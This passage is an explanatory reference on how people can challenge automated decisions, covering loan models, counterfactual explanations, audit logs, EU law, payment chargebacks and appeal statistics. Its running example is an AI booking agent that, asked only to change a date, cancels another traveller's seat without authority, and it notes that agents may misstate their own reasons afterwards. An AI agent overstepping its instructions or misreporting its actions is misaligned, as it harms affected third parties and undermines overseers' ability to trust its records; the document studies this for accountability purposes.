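Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay. For applicant *i*, *y*⁽ⁱ⁾ is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank can't observe this in advance, so it relies on features *x*, such as income and debts. Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish three decisions, where 1 means "lend" and 0 means "reject":

- The normatively correct decision is *d*\*(*i*) = *y*⁽ⁱ⁾. The bank lends if the applicant would in fact repay.
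- The epistemically correct decision is *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise. Here *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and *τ* is the threshold the bank has chosen, which reflects how much risk it accepts.
- The actual decision is *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise. Here *p̂* is the model's estimate of the probability, and *x̃* stands for the features in the bank's records. Either can be wrong.

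A decision is normatively contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) differs from *d*\*(*i*), and epistemically contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) differs from *d*(*x*). Both tests use the bank's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside the separate complaint that the threshold is unfair.

As an illustration, take a threshold of 0.7 and three applicants whom the bank rejects because the model gives each of them a 0.60 chance of repaying:

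| Applicant | Would repay? | True probability | Epistemically contestable? | Normatively contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| Elif | No | 0.85 | Yes | No |

Carla's record includes a debt she has already paid off, which lowers the model's estimate of her chance of repaying. Dev would repay, but what the bank knows about him justifies rejecting him. What the bank knows about Elif justifies a loan, although she will lose her job and default. Nobody can know that when she and Carla complain, so Elif has as good a case as Carla.

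### Why explanations rarely overturn a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different result. Using German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom their model rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. They had let this model overfit, and it was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so the applicant might suspect a mistake, but the mistake could just as well be the approval at 1,382 as the rejection.

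A simpler example from the same work shows how this can happen. Each applicant has a single feature, a number *x* between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying, and the bank's approval threshold is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates this probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant with *x* = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, so the bank rejects the application. With *x* = 0.26, the estimate would be 0.52 and the bank would approve it.

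If such similar people should get the same decision, the bank is wrong about one of them. But their true probabilities are 0.20 and 0.26, so the bank should reject both. The counterfactual reveals an error, but the applicant's own rejection is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable" because the bank makes a wrong decision somewhere near the person's case.

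Explanations based on features can show even less. LIME, a common method, estimates whether each feature pushes the result up or down near the person's case. For an applicant with *x* = 0.6 in the same example, LIME would show that a higher *x* lowers the estimate, when it should raise it. The estimate is wrong, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but the bank is still right to approve this applicant and everyone whose *x* is within 0.1 of theirs. Anchors, another method, finds conditions that almost guarantee a decision. If those conditions conflict with common sense, that again shows only that there is an error nearby.

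All of this assumes the person's common sense is right, which it may not be. Most models also make some errors, so finding one is a reason to look more closely rather than to reverse the decision.

### Evidence about the person's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three stronger kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose six of ten such models reject an applicant and four approve. Whichever answer is correct, at least four of the ten are wrong. The chance that a model picked at random is wrong about this person is therefore at least the smaller of the two shares:

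*P*(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that reject)

This assumes that the bank's data about the person are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The smaller share can never exceed 50%, so this bound alone can't show that a rejection is more likely wrong than right. The bound seems a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically.

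Wrong input data are a more decisive ground for a challenge. If Carla proves that she paid off the debt, the bank can run the model again, and an estimate above 0.7 should get her the loan. The bank could object only by doubting its own model. But Carla has to know what the bank has recorded about her and be able to test whether correcting it would change the result.

The last kind is an overlooked fact that overrides the result. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and a version history that the school's software never used. The new fact *e* overrides the result if *d*ₓ(*x*) ≠ *d*ₓ,ₑ(*x*, *e*), meaning that the correct decision changes when *e* is added to the original features *x*. Dev could use this route if he had, say, a signed contract for a better job. But the bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so he would have to argue about how much it matters.

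Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds for a threshold of 0.5 but not for every threshold. A very cautious bank that learns more about its applicants may have fewer defaults but reject more people who would have repaid, and so make more mistakes overall. The case for considering new evidence is still strong, because such a bank cares more about defaults than about the total number of mistakes.

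### Starting a review and winning it

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between enough evidence to start a review and enough to overturn the decision. They define contestability by the lower standard, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Freiesleben and colleagues. The applicant who would have got a larger loan hasn't shown that the rejection was wrong, but has given the bank a good reason to check.

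Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, then the decision depended on something the employer isn't allowed to consider. This is evidence about the applicant's own case, not just a similar one. But many counterfactuals can be true at once, so an employer could tell the applicant that another year of experience would have been enough and not mention race. Checking every combination of characteristics also takes a lot of work, because a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

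Counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find errors in the data. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts and income is wrong. She would discover the error only if the bank happened to give her a counterfactual about that item. Showing her the record would be much easier.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put several of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask, because people may not recognise which facts are relevant. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets contain less iron. He has thalassemia, which tends to cause excess iron, but he needs some medical knowledge to see that this undermines the prediction. The proposal is similar in practice to that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who also want people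 to be able to test the model with a limited number of inputs.

### What changes when the object is an action

Whether the agent was wrong to cancel Ben's seat depends on who had permitted it, what Ana had asked for, what the agent knew and whom the cancellation affected. The agent didn't compare a score with a threshold, and no fact that emerges later, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, will show whether it was right.

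Disagreement between models therefore matters much less. If the agent cancelled the seat in nine out of ten repeated runs, that would show the error was predictable, but not that anyone had allowed it. Testing an agent is also harder than testing a loan model, because someone would need a copy of the airline's system as it was that day, and an agent can make different choices when it runs the same task twice. But Ben doesn't have to prove anything about probabilities, because the action left records of what the agent did.

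People also disagree about what they should be able to challenge. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The framework covered challenges to the "use or output" of an algorithm, but some submissions wanted to add the system's design, its training data or the way an organisation deployed it. Ben could likewise reasonably complain about a harness that asks for approval of payments but not of cancellations. However, he would need to know much more about the system than he would to challenge a single action.

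The table sets out four possible grounds for challenging a single action. They are this reference's own synthesis, not a legal test:

| Ground | Record that would prove it | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority for the action | The permissions in force at the time, and the rules on who may cancel whose seat | Uncertain, because she gave the agent access to the whole booking | Strong, if the rules required his consent |
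| Departure from the instruction | Ana's original message and the exact tool call | Strong, because she asked for a new date and not for a cancellation | Useful, if he can see her message |
| Reliance on false information | What the lookup returned, and what the airline's data showed at that moment | Weak, because the lookup was correct | Weak, for the same reason |
| Harm to someone who never agreed | The airline's record of the cancellation, and a complete record of any requests sent to Ben | Doesn't cover the £180 fee if she approved it | Strong |

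A challenge can succeed on one ground and fail on another. If Ana had told the agent to cancel Ben's seat, it would have followed her instruction, but Ben could still argue that she had no right to give it. His dispute would then be mainly with Ana.

The agent missed that Ben still needed to fly home, which is closer to the overlooked facts that Freiesleben and colleagues describe than to false information. The ground of false information would apply if the lookup had listed only one passenger, or if it had shown Ana a fee of £90 and the airline had charged £180.

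The last ground requires more than harm. Ben has a claim because the seat was already his. When someone buys the last seat on a flight, the next customer is harmed without having agreed to it, but has no valid complaint.

### Whose records count as proof

*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five questions an auditor has to answer about an action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. If a required piece of evidence is missing, the auditor can't reach a verdict, however detailed the rest of the record is.

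Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this to an invented firm whose policy requires a person to authorise every external email with an attachment before its agent sends it. Three parties keep records. The agent logs its actions, a separate server logs each permission, and the mail system logs each delivery. The records support different verdicts on four emails:

- For one email, all three records match, so it met the policy.
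- For another, the agent's log shows that the user clicked to confirm in the chat, but the server's complete log contains no matching permission. The email broke the policy.
- For another, the server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell.
- The mail system also shows an email that is missing from the agent's log. The agent may have sent it, or a person may have used the same account.

One unauthorised email disproves the claim that the firm always follows its policy, but to prove the claim, the firm would have to show that no email is missing from the records. This difference helps Ben because he is challenging only one action. The airline's record can show that the cancellation happened, though perhaps not whether Ana or her agent made it. Proving that nobody asked him is harder, because the lack of a request in the log is evidence only if the log would have recorded one.

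A log's value as evidence also depends on who keeps it. Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which a harness kept a tamper-evident log of its own activity. Each entry contained a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits would show. Checking these fingerprints revealed none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. Fingerprints can expose changes to existing entries, but not events that the harness left out or recorded falsely from the start. The airline's record is therefore better evidence of the cancellation than the harness's log. But the airline doesn't have Ana's instruction, so Ben would need the harness's log for that.

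The agent's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence than either. If Ana asks why it cancelled the seat, the model writes a new answer, which may not match what led to the tool call. The answer could be that Ben no longer needed the seat, or that Ana had approved the cancellation. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also produce the explanation that justifies it. The test by Dai and colleagues involved logs, so it doesn't show how often agents misstate their reasons. Even an honest explanation wouldn't prove that anyone had authorised the cancellation.

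An explanation can still be a useful lead. If the agent says it treated the seat as a leftover, Ben knows to ask for the result of the lookup. The recorded call and the airline's data can then confirm or contradict the explanation.

### Access to evidence compared with explanation

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that people who want to challenge a decision need access to evidence more than an explanation. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 can't check the calculation, compare it with similar cases or test whether a correction would change it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant couldn't verify the risk score a court had used in sentencing him. According to Stewart, the state's supreme court acknowledged the problem but upheld the use of the score.

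Stewart collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. A case counted as a success if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the person, a court order or a formal finding against the organisation. Among resolved cases, 101 of 109 succeeded when the challengers had at least some access to evidence, compared with 1 of 11 when they had none. The quality of the explanation made little difference:

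| Explanation given | Success with access to evidence | Success without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

(This table counts 13 resolved cases without access, not 11. The difference is too small to matter.)

We can't conclude from these figures that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people may drop a case once the evidence shows nothing wrong. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still undecided, which leaves only 11 decided cases for comparison.

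The way Stewart gathered and classified the cases probably widened the gap too. The sources included published enforcement actions, settlements and formal findings, most of which are successes by definition. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. People with specific claims would be more likely to win anyway. One researcher did all the coding. A second pass over 50 cases gave nearly the same results, but that doesn't remove this bias.

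But the argument for access doesn't depend much on the numbers. A person who can't see the relevant record may lose even when it would have proved them right. Access isn't always enough, though. In six of the cases, people examined a platform's algorithms in full and still lost, because US law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

Stewart proposes letting people who receive an adverse decision test the system that made it. In the main example, an employer's software gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71, so the employer has to justify the difference. She chooses what to change, unlike with an ordinary counterfactual explanation. Ben has less use for such tests because checking the records of one cancellation would be enough. Tests could help show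 a pattern, such as an agent regularly giving up the seats of passengers other than its user.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the cost of records

A full trace of Ana's task could contain her messages, card details and plans for other trips, which Ben doesn't need and shouldn't see. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each person a separate view of the same action record. Ben's would show the cancellation, the authority behind it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. This is sensible, but whoever prepares his view could leave out evidence that helps him. An independent reviewer with access to the full trace would reduce that risk.

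Ways to challenge an agent's action seem rare, at least in public descriptions of agents. In Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 63 papers and documents, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for loan applicants than for Ben. Several of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed warned that secrecy leaves people little basis for a challenge. Stewart proposes letting people test a system up to 50 times without seeing how it works inside. Huang and Grote point out that answers to many queries can help someone copy a model or infer private data, but a strict limit makes it harder to find the error. Ben mostly avoids this problem because he can show, without learning how the model works internally, that nobody authorised the cancellation.

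Keeping records and answering challenges also costs money. Stewart estimates that testing would add a single-digit percentage to a system's deployment cost, based partly on US credit report disputes, which cost $5 to $10 each to handle. These comparisons are of little use for agents, since recreating an airline's booking system for a test would cost far more than changing a number on a loan form. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could be burdensome, but suggest that if an organisation can't support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision at all. This argument is persuasive for loans and cancelled seats, but not for every flight search. An operator could keep detailed evidence only for actions that spend money, can't easily be undone or affect someone else.

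Stewart proposes keeping the evidence for three years, with missing records counting against the organisation. That would give Ben plenty of time, but if full traces were stored that long, a leak could expose three years of Ana's private messages. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting a different period for each type of action and preserving more once a dispute begins. For bookings, the period should start on the date of the flight, because a passenger like Ben may not discover the cancellation until he tries to check in.

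## How a challenge proceeds from notice to remedy

Ben has strong grounds for a challenge, but he also needs someone who must hear it and can act on it. Governments faced this problem long before software companies did, so Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, looked to Australian administrative law and listed the features that help or hinder a person challenging a government decision, such as one about a visa or a welfare payment. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research on automated decisions and identified five features and six development practices that make a system easier to challenge.

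Together with Shi and DiFranzo's advice on disputes, this work suggests a procedure that could get Ben his seat back. Nobody has tested the whole procedure. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) points out that Alfrink and colleagues' framework lacks validation and practical examples, and Lyons and colleagues drew their list informally from the lead author's legal training and government experience.

### Notice and filing

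Good practice in Australian administrative law is to warn people of a decision that is likely to go against them and let them respond. For Ben, this would mean a message while the cancellation was still pending. If he got none, he should learn from a notice afterwards that an agent cancelled his return seat, who asked for the change, and how long he has to get the seat back. Without any notice, he may find out at the check-in desk, when the rest of the procedure is of little use.

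The notice needs an action identifier, a reference number for this one cancellation. Shi and DiFranzo want every dispute to start with this identifier, so that Ben can identify the event without seeing Ana's messages or the rest of the trace. The booking reference isn't specific enough, because it also covers the date change and the fee. The operator and the airline should both store the identifier. Otherwise the airline might find a valid request from Ana's account and close the case.

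Ben also needs one named organisation that must answer him. Ana's employer, the operator of the agent, the developer of the model and the airline may all have played a part, and each could blame another. For instance, the airline carried out a valid request, and the developer may not control the booking tool. The operator is usually the best choice because it has the trace and can change the harness, although it would need an arrangement with the airline to restore a seat. If Ana runs open-source software on her own computer, she may be the only operator.

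To appeal a government decision in Australia, a person needs standing, which can mean that the decision affected them. Ben would pass that test, but he isn't the account holder, so a complaint form that works only for account holders would exclude him. The operator still has to check his identity, or a stranger could use the form to alter other people's trips.

Filing a challenge can also fail for practical reasons. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West in which social media users said that platforms offered an appeal without explaining how to make one, or never replied. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting a third party represent the person harmed, so that the burden doesn't fall entirely on them.

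### Preserving the trace and the seat

When Ben files a challenge, the operator should immediately stop any scheduled deletion of the relevant trace, or the evidence may disappear while he waits. Alfrink and colleagues recommend recording the inputs, the state of the model and the decision rules at the time. For an agent, that includes the harness version and Ana's permissions. If the operator keeps only a list of tool calls, the reviewer may judge the action by rules that weren't in force when the agent took it.

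The operator should also suspend further effects. The agent must not change the booking, and the airline should hold Ben's seat if it is still available. Otherwise Ben could win the challenge and still lose the seat. If the seat had a 10% chance of being sold each day, the chance that it was still available would be 48% after a week and 4% after 30 days. But a hold costs the airline money, and people could abuse it to reserve seats without paying. A short automatic hold, which the reviewer can extend if the challenge looks plausible, would limit both problems.

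### Independent review

The reviewer must be independent of the agent and of whoever first approved the action. If Ana approved the cancellation and then reviewed the challenge to it, she would be judging her own decision, and she might be reluctant to admit that she hadn't read the request.

In the Australian system, the agency that made a decision usually reviews it first, and the person may then be able to go to an outside body. A merits review examines whether the decision was right and can replace it, while a judicial review examines only whether the process was lawful and can order the original decision-maker to decide again. Ben needs a merits review because, if the harness had no rule about other passengers' seats, a reviewer who checked only whether the agent had followed the rules would find nothing wrong.

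Alfrink and colleagues stress that the reviewer needs the power to change the result and access to more information than the system supplied. A support worker who sees only "removed unused return flight" and can only apologise has neither. They also treat a challenge as an exchange of arguments. If Ana says she thought Ben was taking the train home, Ben should get a chance to reply. Human reviewers can be biased too, so the framework recommends comparing their performance with the software's.

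### The answer, the remedy and the rule

An Australian statement of reasons gives the findings on important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. Ben's could be short, stating that the agent cancelled his seat when Ana had asked only for a new date and nobody had asked Ben, so the cancellation was unauthorised. If the reviewer answers only that the agent removed a flight that no longer matched the booking, that explains how the cancellation happened but doesn't justify it. Ben then can't tell whether the reviewer considered his evidence, and he has nothing specific to dispute before an outside body.

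Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accuracy alone doesn't make people accept automated power, and that they also need credible, impartial review with published timelines. The deadline for answering Ben's challenge should depend on his flight, since a 30-day deadline is useless if he flies on Friday. The operator should also face a consequence for missing the deadline, because otherwise it can reject a challenge by ignoring it. For instance, it might have to buy Ben a replacement ticket if it hasn't answered a day before departure.

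The remedy can be a new decision, compensation or a reversal. Ben would want his old seat or, if that's not possible, another flight at the operator's expense. If the reviewer can't order either, he may get a correct explanation but still have to pay for his own trip home.

Abiri wants remedies to fix the rules as well as the outcome. The operator could add a rule that sends any cancellation of another passenger's seat to that passenger for approval. Without this rule, the agent may cancel the seat of someone who never complains. The operator should also search its records for similar cancellations because, as Lyons and colleagues note, individual challenges can miss systemic problems. But adding a checkpoint after every successful challenge would create more requests that people approve without reading, so it makes sense to find out first how common the problem is.

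### How rarely public documents describe a challenge

Shi and DiFranzo's audit shows how little of this appears in public descriptions of agents. They examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical guides and governance frameworks, and recorded how clearly each described various functions:

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |
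| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Tool mediation (how the agent acts through tools) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because one document was not applicable.) The only clear case of contestability was the framework by Alfrink and colleagues, which isn't about a running agent. Many documents mentioned something relevant, such as human review or feedback, but didn't specify who would review a complaint or what could happen as a result. 30 of the 63 documents clearly described effects on third parties, so a complete neglect of other people doesn't explain this gap.

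The audit measures public documentation, not hidden controls. A company could have a good complaints department that its engineering documents never mention, and there is little reason to discuss one in a paper about a new benchmark. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that were rich in technical detail rather than a representative sample, and they don't report having a second coder check their work. The audit is therefore good evidence that Ben couldn't learn from these documents how to bring a challenge, but poor evidence about whether anyone would help him if he tried.

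Shi and DiFranzo then follow three kinds of action from permission to challenge. They assembled these paths from mechanisms described in the documents, so none describes a real incident.

In the repository path, a coding agent changes code that several people share. The record of its edits is excellent, and a person often reviews them before they enter the main version. That review comes too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service or a command has exposed a password. A colleague whose file changed can usually comment, but the documents rarely specify a right to an answer, a deadline or a remedy.

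In the browser path, an agent does office work across several web applications. One login may give it access to systems the user never had in mind, and the instruction "Update the project" doesn't authorise changes to a coworker's record. Even if one application can undo a change, another may already have sent a message about it. The coworker may see that a record has changed but not know that an agent changed it, so the identifier has to work across all the applications.

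The service path, in which a retail or airline agent changes orders and bookings under a company's policies, is the closest to Ben's case. Shi and DiFranzo want the checkpoint to show the exact itinerary, the final price and every traveller affected, because "shall I proceed?" may reveal too little. Even an action that follows the policy and leaves a complete log can harm a traveller who has nowhere to complain.

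The programmer mostly needs someone who is required to respond, while the office worker first needs to know that an agent was involved. Ben may need both.

### What European law requires

EU law already requires parts of such a procedure, but only for some actions:

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies | Agent actions outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, and a chance to state one's view and contest the decision | Since 25 May 2018 | Those with meaningful human involvement, or without a legal or similarly significant effect |
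| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can oversee, override and stop | From 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I | Those of systems that aren't high-risk, such as most booking and coding agents |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 | Those outside Annex III, in critical infrastructure, or without a significant effect on a person |
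| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A free complaint to the platform, open for at least six months | Since 17 February 2024 for most platforms | Everything except a platform's decisions about content, accounts and similar matters |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Access to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding | Since 17 February 2024 for most platforms | The same as for Article 20 |

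The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably gives Ben his best argument. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Losing a seat he had a contract for could well count as a legal effect. Article 22(3) requires safeguards when the law allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or because the person has explicitly consented.

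But if Ana clicked "Allow", the organisation could argue that a person made the decision. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities says that token human involvement isn't enough, so it could matter whether she read the request. Ben would also have to establish who was responsible for using his data. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, so it might not apply to Ana if this were a family holiday instead of a work trip.

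A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 (Council of the EU, 2026). Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that screens job applicants could fall under Article 14, but Ana's booking agent almost certainly wouldn't. Article 14 imposes a duty on the companies that build high-risk systems and doesn't let an affected person demand a review.

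Article 86 gives affected people their own right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if a person took part in the decision. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 didn't change, and Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions.

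Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have little effect before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. Courts may read these provisions differently, but a rejected job applicant may not yet be able to get an explanation under Article 86. Even when the article fully applies, it won't require anyone to reverse the decision.

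People can also complain to a regulator under Article 85 of the AI Act. The amendments give the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which could include agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but it wouldn't get Ben his seat back.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to a full procedure. Platforms must explain their answers to complaints and reverse wrong decisions. They can't decide complaints solely by automated means. If a marketplace's agent suspended a seller for breaking its rules, the seller could use Articles 20 and 21, unless the marketplace was small enough to be exempt. Ben can't use them, because cancelling a flight isn't content moderation. Ana couldn't use them either if her own agent deleted one of her posts, because the platform wouldn't have made that decision.

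### Disputing a payment the agent made

Payment disputes already have a working procedure, at least for the person who paid. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that in the US, the bank that issued a card generally reimburses the cardholder first for an unauthorised payment. The bank can then pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant has enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

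That evidence is harder to interpret when an agent makes the purchase. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The bank would see that the airline charged Ana's card £180, but not whether she had agreed to a fee. The harness's trace could show this, but the bank doesn't have the trace.

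Card companies are starting to allocate these losses differently. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* says the merchant still usually pays unless it wins the dispute. But it also reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for the actions of registered agent providers, without setting up a separate dispute procedure. American Express has instead promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Whether Ana loses the £180 might therefore depend on which card she used.

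Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it has an interest in how people see this problem. If it is right that no rule makes the agent's provider liable, the provider has less reason to prevent such mistakes, even though it is best placed to do so. Chargeflow (2026) also says that, as of November 2026, no law in force in the US, EU or UK was written specifically for purchases by agents. General payment and consumer law still applies.

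The existing categories don't fit well either. TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* observes that none of the dispute reason codes covers an agent that misread the buyer's intent. Ana can't honestly say that a thief used her card, and the airline did change her flight. She would have to argue that letting an agent manage her booking didn't authorise this particular fee.

If Ana's card paid for the whole trip, Ben has no payment to dispute. Even if he paid for his own ticket, a chargeback would refund the fare but not restore his seat. TinyFish argues that chargebacks are powerful because somebody has to pay, and that areas such as code review and customer support have no equivalent. A challenge procedure for agents would need an equivalent. Otherwise, operators could admit mistakes without consequence and keep making them.

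### Letting a model judge the appeal

Human review is slow and expensive, so organisations may want a model to judge challenges. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) built such a system for sellers appealing against restrictions on an online marketplace. In the existing process, one person rejects an appeal and a second re-examines it. The system is designed to match the second person's decision.

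The system first breaks past cases down into the evidence, the reviewers' checks, what those checks implied and the final decision. For a new appeal, it finds similar cases, lists the checks that settled them and looks for the evidence each check needs. If evidence for a critical check is missing, it requests that evidence, such as a supplier's original invoice, instead of deciding.

On past cases, the system agreed with the second reviewer 95.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a plain language model. Letting the plain model request more information raised its score to 87.5%. Much of the improvement therefore came from not forcing a decision. The scoring counted a request for more information as correct if the evidence was insufficient.

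The test set had only 27 cases, and the second reviewer had granted 19 of those appeals. Granting every appeal would have scored 70%, about the same as the plain model. The three percentages above fit 23, 17 and 21 correct out of 24, but no whole numbers of cases out of 27, so three cases may be missing from those scores. With 23 correct out of 24, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

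The system then ran on 136 live appeals, while people still made the decisions. Du and colleagues report 97.1% agreement in one part of the paper and 96.3% in another. Their detailed results imply 132 agreements and four disagreements. In three, the system asked for more information about appeals that people rejected. In the fourth, it would have rejected an appeal that people granted. They emphasise that it would never have reinstated a seller whom people kept blocked, which is the mistake the marketplace most wants to avoid, though a wrongful rejection is worse for the seller.

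The usual objection to review by a second model is that it may repeat the first one's error. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would "simply result in the same decision". The relevant measure is how many of the agent's wrong decisions the reviewer reverses, not its overall accuracy. If an agent is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, a reviewer that always agrees with it will be right 90% of the time without correcting a single error.

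The marketplace system did well by that measure, granting 47 of the 48 live appeals that people granted. But people had made the original rejections, so the study doesn't show whether a model can catch another model's mistakes. Two models may miss the same mistakes, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that even a different model can fail if it relies on the same incomplete record.

New evidence probably matters more than a new model. Du and colleagues found that successful appeals averaged 4.9 checks, compared with 2.0 for the others, and say that second reviewers often reverse decisions because they check things the first reviewer didn't. In one case, a customer had received expired food. The seller won after reviewers examined inventory records, a warehouse inspection and the supplier, but this took 107 days.

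In Ben's case, even the model that made the mistake would have a good chance of finding it if it checked with the airline whose seat it was and searched for any record of his consent.

Alfrink and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that software can't take part in a real exchange about why a decision was justified. This is a good reason not to let a model reject a challenge by itself, but a weaker reason not to let it grant one. Ben would rather have a model restore his seat in five minutes than have a person do it after the flight has left.

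A sensible compromise might be to let the model grant clear challenges where the remedy is cheap and easy to reverse, and to send everything else to a person. For complaints to platforms, the Digital Services Act would still require human supervision whether the complaint is granted or rejected. If the marketplace had let its system grant appeals but not reject them, it could have settled 47 of the 136 live cases automatically, matching the human decision in each, and left the other 89 for people to review.

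## Who challenges automated decisions and how often they succeed

Such a procedure would help Ben only if people in his position used it and won. The best figures on this come from areas where organisations must by law count challenges, and two of these areas involve a lot of automation. In the EU, social media platforms and online marketplaces report complaints about their decisions on users' content and accounts. In the US, private health insurers report appeals against refusals to cover treatment. Neither set of figures covers an agent like Ana's, so they are only a rough guide to how often people would challenge such an agent's decisions.

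### Complaints to online platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform itself. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions this way in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million but didn't disclose the results, so the rate for all 63.1 million could be anywhere from 28% to 56%. Rates for individual services vary from 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN to 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

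The share of decisions that people challenge is harder to determine, because the official sources disagree about how many decisions there were. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the platforms' reports with a public database to which platforms must send a record of each decision. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its rules in one half-year, but the database contains only 169 million for the same period. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints would be 6% of the first figure or 9% of the second. YouTube's 7 million complaints are 23% of its actions on users' content, or 9% if its actions on advertisements are included. These shares are rough, partly because some complaints are about content that a platform left up.

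TikTok marked 91% of its records in the database as fully automated. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The data from some other platforms are much less useful. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but didn't mark any decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared. These sources also don't separate reversals of automated decisions from reversals of human ones, so we can't tell which kind is more likely to be reversed on review.

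Platforms have to tell users about a decision against them and how to challenge it, but users seem to challenge fewer than one in ten of TikTok's decisions. Ben may get no notice, so he is probably less likely to complain than a TikTok user with an equally good case.

### Disputes that go to an outside body

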